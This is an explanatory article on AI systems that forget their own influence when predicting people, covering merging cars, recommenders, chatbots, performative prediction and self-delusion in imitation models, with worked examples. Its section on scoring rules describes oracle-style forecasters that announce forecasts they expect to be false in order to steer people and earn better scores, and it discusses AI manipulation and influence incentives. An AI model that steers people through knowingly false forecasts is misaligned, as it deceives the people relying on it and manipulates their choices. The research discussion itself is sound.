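# AI systems that forget their own influence when predicting people

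## The error and the terms needed to describe it

Many AI systems predict what a person will do and also act on that person. A driverless car predicts whether another driver will brake, while its own movements give that driver a reason to brake. A recommender system, which picks the films or posts a user sees, estimates the user's tastes from clicks on items it selected. These systems make an error when they predict a person's behaviour as if their own actions, advice or predictions did not affect that behaviour.

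Researchers in several fields have described the error under different names. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe a "prediction-intervention mismatch" in driving, and Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe "self-delusions" in language models. Sometimes the forecast is itself the action. For example, a bank's high risk score raises an applicant's interest rate, which helps cause the default. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review this loop, called performative prediction, in *When Predictions Shape Reality*.

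### A car that wants to merge

The numbers in this example are invented. A driverless car is at the end of a slip road, beside a lane of dense traffic. It can join the lane only if the driver coming up behind yields, meaning slows enough to leave a gap. The developers have records of 1,000 similar encounters between human drivers. The driver behind yielded in 100 of the 1,000 encounters (10%). A human merged in 80 of the 1,000, and the driver behind yielded in 76 of those 80 (95%). If the driverless car began to merge now, there would be a 70% chance of the driver behind yielding.

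The 10% is a *marginal prediction*, P(yield), a forecast of a person's behaviour that leaves out what the system itself will do. The 95% is a *conditional prediction*, P(yield | merge), a forecast for cases in which an observer saw a certain action, estimated from past records. The 70% is an *interventional prediction*, P(yield | do(merge)), a forecast of what happens if the system itself takes the action. In *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do() notation, defines P(Y = y | do(X = x)) as the probability that Y = y if someone set X to x across the whole population. A randomised experiment estimates this probability.

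The gap between 95% and 70% arises because the people in the records mostly merged once the other driver had made room or looked about to. Suppose that 100 of the drivers behind were inclined to let someone in and 900 were not. The people merging could often tell which kind of driver was behind them from a slight drop in speed, but the records don't include that drop.

| Driver behind | Encounters | Human merged | Yielded to the merge | Yielded without a merge |
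|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | 100 | 68 | 68 | 24 |
| Pressing | 900 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 76 | 24 |

Obliging drivers always yield to a merge, and pressing drivers yield two times in three. Humans seldom merged in front of pressing drivers, so most of the 80 merges were in front of obliging ones. A car that began to merge in all 1,000 encounters would face the full mix of drivers, 10% obliging and 90% pressing, and the chance of yielding would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.70. The driver's disposition is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that affects both the recorded action and the person's behaviour. If the car could see the disposition, it could read the right rate from the matching row.

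A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The humans in the example followed one too, roughly "wait until there is room". The developers' *logged data* are records of past interactions collected under an earlier policy, so the 95% figure describes what happened under that policy.

Suppose the car begins a merge it can still abandon when the forecast chance that the driver behind will yield is above 50%, and commits irreversibly, at speed, when the chance is above 90%. With the marginal prediction, the forecast is 10% for every driver, so the car waits forever, even though most drivers would make room if it began to move. With the conditional prediction, the car commits at speed in front of the first driver, based on an expected failure rate of 5 in 100 when the real rate is 30 in 100. With the interventional prediction, the forecast is 70%, so the car begins to merge but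 can still pull back.

### Three forms of the error

A car that leaves its own actions out of its forecasts of people can end up waiting. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes cars that plan around people as if they were obstacles, and so get stuck at four-way stops or never manage to merge on a highway. Roboticists call a related failure the freezing robot problem. According to *INTERACT* (2026), most existing models of road users' movements still forecast from past context alone and leave out what the car itself intends to do.

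Timid driving does not prove that a car has this fault, though. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that early cars from the robotaxi company Waymo would always let the other driver go at a four-way stop. Waymo has since made them more "confidently assertive", reasoning that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Nobody in the interview attributes the earlier behavior to a prediction model. A car with perfect interventional predictions would yield just as often if its makers had set a high enough threshold for moving.

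In a chatbot, the same omission produces a user model whose forecast does not change with what the chatbot says. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this. They took records of 42 people who had played a repeated game of cooperation and defection against five agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and each prompted to show a different personality. Eight other language models then forecast every decision. People cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one, while the forecasts averaged 64.5% and 63.1%. Each person met all five agents in random order, so differences between groups of people cannot explain the 16-point gap in cooperation. However, the forecasting models were not playing, so they missed another system's influence rather than their own. A chatbot that used such a forecaster to choose between the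 two personalities would get almost the same forecast for both.

A planner that uses a conditional prediction to choose its action treats that action as evidence about the person. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated a robot car and a human-driven car, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way, but it accelerated hard instead. Given the robot's whole trajectory as an observation, the model predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot drove that trajectory in the simulation, the human car did not always yield, and when it did, it began to slow much later than predicted. The model was one in which both cars react to each other, so a slow car that keeps accelerating is usually one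 whose counterpart has already held back. The later part of the robot's trajectory was therefore evidence that the human had yielded. A real driver does not know the robot's plan in advance and cannot react to acceleration that has not happened yet.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the chatbot version of the error with an imagined fast-food assistant. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when next asked. The model conditions on its own answer as if it came from somebody who knows the menu. Such a person's answer would be good evidence, but the model sampled its answer from its own uncertain forecast, so the answer adds no evidence about the menu. A chatbot can make the same error about its user. Counsellors mostly say "you sound angry" to angry people, so a chatbot that has just said it may go on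 to predict an angry person's replies, whether or not the user is angry.

In the remaining form of the error, the system treats the result of its past influence as a fixed trait. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) give a toy example in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. One film viewer likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. It keeps recommending dramas, keeps getting high ratings, and concludes that the two viewers have identical tastes. Neither viewer's taste has changed, but the system's choices have determined which part of each taste it observes.

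AI systems can also influence people's preferences themselves. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, treats human preferences as fixed targets, even though people form and revise them partly through interaction with these systems. If an assistant steers a user towards short answers for months and then records "prefers short answers" as a fact about the user, it may be right about what the user prefers now but wrong about where the preference came from. It would then misjudge what the user would come to want with a different assistant.

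These forms of the error can bias predictions in opposite directions. In the merging example, leaving the action out understates the chance of yielding by 60 percentage points, and reading the action as evidence overstates it by 25. Making every system assume more influence over people would therefore correct the stationary car's error but increase the reckless car's.

### Inaccuracy and manipulation

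A forecaster can be wrong about people without making this error. Suppose the car's model puts the chance of yielding at 60% if the car merges and 15% if it waits, when the table implies 70% and 7.5%. These forecasts are inaccurate, but they change with the car's action in the right direction. The marginal prediction of 10% matches the records exactly but is useless for deciding whether to merge. In real forecasts, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the average bias across all five agents was close to zero, because forecasts that were too low for some agents offset forecasts that were too high for others. A check for the error therefore has to compare forecasts with behaviour separately for each action.

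More data reduces ordinary inaccuracy but may not correct a system's failure to account for its own influence. Pearl points out that a statistician's starting guesses about the size of a parameter matter less as the sample grows, while a mistaken assumption about what causes what distorts the results as much in a large sample as in a small one.

The error is also distinct from deliberate manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It says a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves the word "manipulation" for influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. A system whose model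 contains no path from its own action to the person cannot plan along that path, but its influence may still change the person, cause harm and go unnoticed.

The boundary is not sharp. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Baron's account, in which a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about the means. A recommender built with no regard for its effects might come close to meeting that description. Carroll and colleagues also describe designers who introduce the error on purpose. If a training rule rewards a system for changing people (an *influence incentive*), one remedy is to have the system optimise with an inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no effect on chosen parts of the user's state. The incentive remains, but the system does not act on it. Correcting the error everywhere is not obviously desirable, mainly because it can serve as a safeguard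 in this setting.

### Why the kind of study matters

A recording doesn't show what people would have done under a different policy, because observational data "record outcomes only for executed actions", as Ma and colleagues put it. In the merging example, different populations of drivers can produce the same totals. Suppose the invented pressing drivers never yield, and the humans merged 76 times in front of obliging drivers and 4 times in front of pressing ones, while the other 24 obliging drivers yielded unprompted. The bottom row of the table would stay the same, but a car that began to merge would get its gap in 10% of encounters instead of 70%, and the waiting car would have been right. No analysis of the bottom row can distinguish these two populations. Pearl states the general rule that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that every causal conclusion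 rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

An *open-loop test* compares forecasts with a fixed recording, in which nobody can react to the system. Such a test can favor a forecast that makes the error. One way to score forecasts is by their mean squared distance from what happened, counting a yield as 1 and a refusal as 0, so lower scores are better. On the 80 recorded merges, a constant forecast of 95% scores 0.05 and one of 70% scores 0.11, so a developer who relied on the recording would pick the reckless car. In a *closed-loop test*, the system acts and the people or simulated people around it react. If the car begins to merge in all 1,000 encounters of the original table, the 70% forecast does better, scoring 0.21 against 0.27 for the 95% forecast. Tang and colleagues argue that traffic recordings generally favor the wrong model in this way. The recorded drivers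 were reacting to one another, so a conditional model will always beat an interventional one if accuracy on the recording is the only measure.

Logged data avoids this defect if the earlier policy picked its actions at random, because the action then carries no information about the person, and conditional and interventional predictions are the same. Few operators would accept random actions, though. Krauth and colleagues observe that a recommender that chose at random would escape its own feedback but be unacceptably bad to use. Random actions would also be too dangerous for a car merging into traffic.

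Closed-loop results also need careful interpretation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic evidence that scores for matching recorded trajectories do not predict how a system drives in closed loop. They attribute this partly to recorded road users who cannot react, but also to small mistakes that compound and situations unlike the training data. A system that does well on recordings and badly in closed loop may therefore have a fault other than forgetting its own influence. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that closed-loop scores also depend on details of the simulator and the car's controller.

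A benchmark labelled closed-loop can still be an open-loop test of influence on people. In the closed-loop benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car receives fresh simulated views as it moves, but the other vehicles replay their recorded paths and do not react to it. Some simulated drivers do react, but only as they were programmed or trained to, and *DriveE2E* warns that such reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. Tests on real roads avoid that problem, but Tang and colleagues judged them too expensive and dangerous for comparing the two kinds of prediction, so they used recordings instead.

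## Theory of forecasts that change their own outcome

Economists argued about forecasts that alter their own outcomes long before machine learning existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he argued that a forecast published with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that necessarily invalidates it. He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Moriarty can work out where Holmes will get off, Holmes has a reason to get off somewhere else.

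Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices, and Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three accepted that a published forecast changes what people do, but denied that this must make the forecast wrong.

### A forecast that comes true after publication

Take an invented company that offers its customers a new tariff. Before it publishes any forecast, 30% of customers take up the offer. The company then starts telling customers what share of them it expects to accept. Some customers follow the crowd, so when the announced share is q, each customer accepts with probability

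R(q) = 0.3 + 0.2q.

A forecaster that forgets its own influence announces 0.30, the rate in the old records. Then R(0.30) = 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.36, so the forecast is six percentage points too low. If the company announces 0.36 instead, R(0.36) = 0.372, and the forecast is still wrong, though by less. To find an announcement that comes true, the company can solve q = 0.3 + 0.2q, which gives q = 0.375. If the company announces 37.5%, 37.5% of customers accept. This forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is still correct after people react to it.

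The 1954 argument shows that a fixed point exists for any continuous R, meaning any reaction in which a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The difference R(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0, because no share is below 0, and cannot be positive at q = 1, because no share is above 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some q from 0 to 1, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome. In the example, the difference falls from 0.3 to −0.5 and crosses zero at q = 0.375. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several quantities forecast together.

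Grunberg and Modigliani inferred that the main difficulties of social forecasting already arise in private, unpublished forecasts. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that their forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose only half of the company's customers believe it, so that R(q) = 0.3 + 0.1q. A company that assumes full belief announces 37.5%, and 33.75% accept. A correct forecast still exists, but the company cannot know what it is. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

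Continuity can also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose the company phones every customer whose forecast is below 50%, every customer it phones accepts, and nobody else does. Any forecast below 50% then leads to 100% acceptance, and any other forecast leads to 0%, so no forecast comes true. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a forecast crosses a threshold.

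### From one announcement to a trained model

A bank or a recommender trains a model that gives each person a different forecast, rather than announcing one number, and it rarely knows how people will react. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the economists' problem into machine learning. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss (a penalty for wrong forecasts) on a fixed distribution of data. The paper replaces that fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of people's features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. Readers used to causal notation can think of D(θ) as the distribution under do(θ). In the tariff example, the model is the single number q, and D(q) is a population in which a share 0.3 + 0.2q accepts.

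Under the map, the same model must produce the same data whenever someone deploys it, regardless of earlier forecasts. This assumption would fail if customers stopped believing the company after a few bad forecasts.

The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z stands for a person's features and outcome, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average. The parameters θ appear in both the forecasts and the data, so Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to be good. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself bring about.

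These two standards pick different forecasts in the tariff example. Score each forecast by squared distance, as in the merging example, with acceptance in place of yielding. This is called the Brier score. If a share p accepts, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

With p fixed, only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the best forecast for any batch of data is the share observed in it. A forecast is stable if it equals the share it produces, which again gives q = 0.3 + 0.2q, so q = 0.375.

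Substituting p = 0.3 + 0.2q into the score before minimising gives the optimal forecast. The score becomes 0.3 − 0.4q + 0.6q², and its slope, −0.4 + 1.2q, is zero at q = 1/3. When the company announces 33.3%, R(1/3) = 0.3 + 0.067, so 36.7% accept.

| Forecast announced | How the company arrived at it | Share who accept | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | Old records | 0.360 | 0.2340 |
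| 0.360 | Retrained once | 0.372 | 0.2338 |
| 0.372 | Retrained twice | 0.3744 | 0.2342 |
| 0.375 | Stable | 0.375 | 0.2344 |
| 0.333 | Optimal | 0.367 | 0.2333 |

The only forecast in the table that comes true has the worst score, slightly worse than the forgetful forecast of 0.300. The differences are small because the influence is weak.

### Why retraining converges

The usual response to changing data is to collect new data, retrain the model, deploy it, and repeat. In the tariff example, the company announces in each round the share that accepted in the previous one, so the forecasts run 0.30, 0.36, 0.372, 0.3744 and approach 0.375. The company does not need to know R, which partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection. In each round it makes the error described in the previous section, because it treats the latest data as if the next forecast will not change them, but the forecasts still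 approach one that comes true.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ε < γ/β. The three symbols measure the following:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit by which the model's parameters move. Perdomo and colleagues measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of probability into another.
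- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point or a parameter moves by one unit.
- γ is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises as a parameter increases. A loss with γ above zero is shaped like a bowl with no flat stretch, which mathematicians call strongly convex.

To see why this condition is enough, suppose two companies' models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Each company retrains by choosing the model that minimizes its own average loss. Because the slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the two new models are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ, which is below one when ε < γ/β. If one company's model is already stable, retraining leaves it unchanged, and the other company's model gets closer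 to it each round.

For the squared loss (y − q)², where y is the customer's choice, the slope is 2(q − y), so β and γ are both 2. Changing the announced forecast by some amount changes the accepting share by 0.2 times that amount, so ε is 0.2. The error should therefore shrink to a fifth of its size each round, and the forecasts do fall short of 0.375 by 0.075, 0.015, 0.003 and 0.0006.

The condition is tight, meaning that retraining can fail if any one assumption is missing. Suppose customers are contrarian and accept with probability 1 − q. Then ε is 1, which is not below γ/β. Retraining from 0.30 alternates between 0.70 and 0.30 forever, although a forecast of 0.50 would come true. With the phone-call threshold, the forecasts have no value to converge to and alternate between 0 and 1.

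Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real credit-scoring dataset, in which loan applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, and diverged when they could change them a lot. The applicants reacted according to a formula and their actual chance of default did not change, so the experiment tests the theorem but not how real borrowers behave.

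When a model's influence is strong, a stable model still exists if people's reactions are continuous, but finding one can be computationally hard. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) credits Anagnostides and colleagues with a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning that, like finding equilibria in games, it has no known efficient solution. If reactions change abruptly, there is still a stable mixture of several models, from which the operator draws at random.

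A stable model is often close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the tariff example L is 1, so the bound is 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.042. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that an operator can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on its own data and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the operator has to know how every other model would perform on data that nobody has collected. When *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* appeared in 2022, all existing methods for finding optimal models relied on strong assumptions about how people respond.

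### Why a scoring rule can reward a false forecast

An optimal forecast may also be undesirable. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The Brier score and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasters that can affect the outcome and know it. They had in mind proposals for "oracle" AI, a system meant to be safer because it only answers questions about the world. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is out, so honest forecasts are fixed points.

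In the tariff example, a forecaster that knows R and wants the best Brier score announces 33.3% while expecting 36.7%. The formula p(1 − p) + (p − q)² explains why. The second term is the penalty for inaccuracy. The first is the penalty for unpredictable customers, and it is largest when half of them accept. Starting from the honest 37.5%, a slightly lower announcement costs almost nothing in accuracy, because the square of a small error is tiny. It also discourages a few customers, which moves the accepting share further from one half and makes customers easier to predict. The forecaster gains by going lower until the two effects balance, which happens when

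p − q = (slope of R) × (½ − q).

With a slope of 0.2 and q = 1/3, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.167 = 0.033, the gap between 33.3% and 36.7%. By this formula, the best forecast is honest only if it has no influence at that point or equals one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for any number of outcomes, and the tariff example meets that bound exactly.

Stronger influence can make the false forecast much worse. If customers accept with probability 0.15 + 0.6q, the fixed point stays at 0.375, but the expected score is 0.15 + 0.3q − 0.2q², which is lowest at q = 0. The forecaster therefore announces that nobody will accept, and 15% do. Its expected score is 0.15, compared with 0.234 for the honest forecast of 37.5%. Retraining would still converge to 37.5%, since ε = 0.6 is less than γ/β = 1.

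Other proper scoring rules do not remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is some reaction under which the only honest forecast is not the best one. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast has probability zero of being honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and random linear reactions, the average straight-line distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. They chose these reactions for convenience, so the figure shows that large errors are possible but is little evidence of how often real forecasters would face them.

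For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. They prove that the stakes must vary this widely under any rule with the same guarantee. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

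Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts, which they call learning and steering. Suppose the company has settled at 37.5% and considers switching to 33.3%. On the existing data, the new forecast would score 0.2361 instead of 0.2344, so it describes current customers less accurately. Once customers react to it, the score drops to 0.2333, and all of the improvement over 0.2344 comes from steering. A system trained to minimise performative risk therefore has an influence incentive, even if its only task is to forecast.

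Retraining avoids this incentive because it holds the outcome fixed while choosing the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and that they do not favour a fixed point because it would score better. There may still be several fixed points. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Both forecasts are honest, but the chance of a bank run is much higher under the second, and some designs try to control which one a system reaches.

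### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Calibrated forecasts can be found in more cases than the convergence theorem covers. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the event happens in 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen collection of calibration tests even when the forecasts influence the outcome. This holds however abruptly outcomes respond to forecasts, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range and forecasts affect only outcomes, not the features on which they are based.

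The proof allows the forecaster to randomise, so how informative its guarantee is depends on the tests the forecasts must pass. In the phone-call example, the company could announce 49.9% to a random half of its customers and 50.1% to the other half. Everyone in the first half gets a call and accepts, and nobody in the second half does. Half of all customers accept, which matches the average forecast. The forecasts pass any test too coarse to tell 49.9% from 50.1%, but a test that separated the two groups would find both forecasts wrong by about 50 points.

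Even a forecast that passes every test may be useless. Suppose customers follow the company's announcement completely, so that R(q) = q. If the company tells everyone 50%, half accept, and the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But it explains none of the variation between customers, and its Brier score is 0.25. If the company told a random half of its customers 100% and the rest 0%, those forecasts would also come true, with a perfect Brier score of zero. Perdomo proves in general that a forecaster can be calibrated against every bounded test and still have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

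This result limits what anyone can conclude from a good calibration record. Someone who looked only at the company's data would see forecasts of 50%, outcomes of 50%, and no sign that the company had any influence. The record would be the same if the customers had ignored the announcement and tossed coins. A company that decides its customers' choices for them gets a perfect Brier score, so a better score is not necessarily better for the customers.

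### Changing a population and learning about it

So far the company has been able to observe everyone who reacts to its forecasts. In practice it might try the announcement in one town and then use the resulting model across the country. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how wrong a model trained on such a sample can be about the wider population. Their guarantee has one term for ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and another that depends on the share of the sample that changed in response to the forecasts. Collecting more data does not shrink the second term unless that share falls. Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the guarantee for the wider population gets weaker the more a model changes the people it learns from.

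Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the guarantee with German employment records. Job centres may use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and useful training makes those forecasts less accurate. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816 changed within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the logarithmic loss of a model retrained on the changed records would be at most 0.30 higher in the population than in the sample. Influence accounted for 0.29 of that limit and sampling for 0.01. A forecaster that gave everyone a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, so a change in 3% of the sample is enough to make the guarantee weak. The researchers present the calculation as an illustration because a real application would need records of past forecasts, which are usually unavailable. The 0.30 is also a worst-case limit, so the actual gap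 could be much smaller.

In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that confirm the forecasts and everyone else reacts the opposite way. Suppose customers in the trial town follow the crowd as before, but customers elsewhere dislike being told what others do and accept with probability 0.3 − 0.2q. The company retrains until its forecast is exactly right in the town, then announces 37.5% to the whole country, and 22.5% accept. Announcing the forgetful forecast of 30% would have led 24% to accept, an error of 6 points instead of 15. Rodemann and colleagues likewise find that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee. Repeated rounds on the sample still help to estimate how many people elsewhere will react. If customers elsewhere react like those in the town, the retrained forecast is exactly right, so the trade-off matters most when nobody knows whether they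 will.

### What retraining can and cannot deliver

Retraining is a reasonable way to handle influence that nobody has modelled. It needs only data the system already collects, and when it converges, the forecasts fit the people who receive them. It can converge even when the influence is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studied a case in which the expected outcome is a stable part, such as the quality of a video, plus a multiple of the forecast. If that multiple is above one, plain retraining diverges. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large forecasts restores convergence. The resulting numbers are not true forecasts, but they rank items by the stable part. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform ranks an item and 10% on its quality, and repeated retraining still converges to quality. In the simplest version of the model, the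 error shrinks by a tenth each round, so a tenfold reduction takes about 22 rounds.

This ranking depends on the influence being equally strong for every item. Suppose one video has a stable part of 0.30 and a multiple of 0.2, and another has a stable part of 0.25 and a multiple of 0.5. Retraining settles at 0.30/0.8 = 0.375 for the first and 0.25/0.5 = 0.50 for the second, so the video with the smaller stable part ranks higher. The proof also requires every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. The recommender that showed its two film viewers only dramas would not meet that condition.

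Hardt also shows that in the linear case two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the influence. In the tariff example the first round moved the forecast by 0.06 and the second by 0.012, so the influence is 0.012/0.06 = 0.2. The company could then compute the stable part as 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.30 and jump straight to a forecast of 0.30/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds, and it needs a lot of data because the steps are small. Estimating the 0.2 with a standard error of 0.02 would take about 320,000 customers in each round. Announcing 0% to one group and 100% to another would take about 1,150 customers in each group, but the company would be giving them forecasts it knew to be false.

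Once retraining has converged, the forecasts stop changing and the data no longer contain even this evidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. After the company settles on a forecast of 37.5%, it sees 37.5% of its customers accept each month. The data would look the same if 37.5% accepted regardless of the announcement. The company would expect acceptance to stay at 37.5% if it stopped publishing forecasts, but it would fall to 30%. Its interventional prediction is correct for the one announcement it keeps making, but it has no basis for predicting the effect of any other. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a predictor as an intervention in Pearl's sense, and estimating its effect from logged data requires further causal assumptions.

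## Theory of actions mistaken for evidence

The company in the last section learned from the effects of its own announcements. Many systems learn from records of other people's actions. Those people often acted on information that the records leave out, such as a slight drop in another car's speed. A model trained to continue such records correctly learns that an action is evidence of what the actor knew. When the model later chooses actions itself, it may treat its own choices as evidence too, although it never had the missing information. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and explain it with a game.

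### The prize-or-frog game

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records list which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box that the player opens, and O its contents.

A model that only watches the expert does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a chance of ½. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

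P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2, respectively. The model infers that the prize is in box 1, so it predicts with certainty that the expert will find it, and it is always right.

Now the model plays, with no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert by sampling an action from its own forecast of what the expert would do, which gives each box a 50% chance. If the model then adds its choice to the record and applies the same formula, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, even though that box contains a frog half the time.

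The error is in the term P(A=1 | Θ), the chance of the action given the prize's location. For the expert this is 1 or 0, but for a coin toss it is ½ wherever the prize is. With the right value, the formula becomes

P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

A term that has the same value for every location cancels, so intervening is equivalent to omitting it. The predicted chance of a prize is 100% with conditioning and 50% with intervention.

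Once the model has seen what is in the box, the two ways of updating its belief are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Only P(a | θ) drops out. The outcome term stays, so a system can learn from the effects of its action but not from the fact that it chose it.

In a longer game, the error can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, or arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has not been told which arm is best happens to pull arm 3. The probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best then changes as follows.

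| Stage | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| If the arm pays | 82% | 43% |
| If the arm does not pay | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, pulling arm 3 raises the model's belief in that arm from 20% to 33% even when the pull yields no reward, and each further unrewarded pull raises it more.

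Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 rounds with each kind of updating. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one game and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won 5 times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each game. Six games illustrate the mechanism but are too few to estimate how often a model would settle on a wrong arm.

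### When an action does carry information

The two kinds of updating agree if the model has access to what the expert saw. Once Θ is in the record, the choice of box gives no further information about it. They nearly agree if the other observations almost determine the hidden factor, and Ortega and colleagues expect this in many practical domains. For example, if a user has written ten furious messages, it hardly matters whether a chatbot also counts its own "you sound angry" as evidence.

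If the hidden factor stays hidden, the right prediction depends on what causes what. Suppose the game had a host who waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in the chosen box. The opened box would always hold the prize, as in the original game, so the records alone could not distinguish the two games. But in this version the choice determines the location, so P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) is 1, and a model that picked a box by tossing a coin would be correct to predict a prize.

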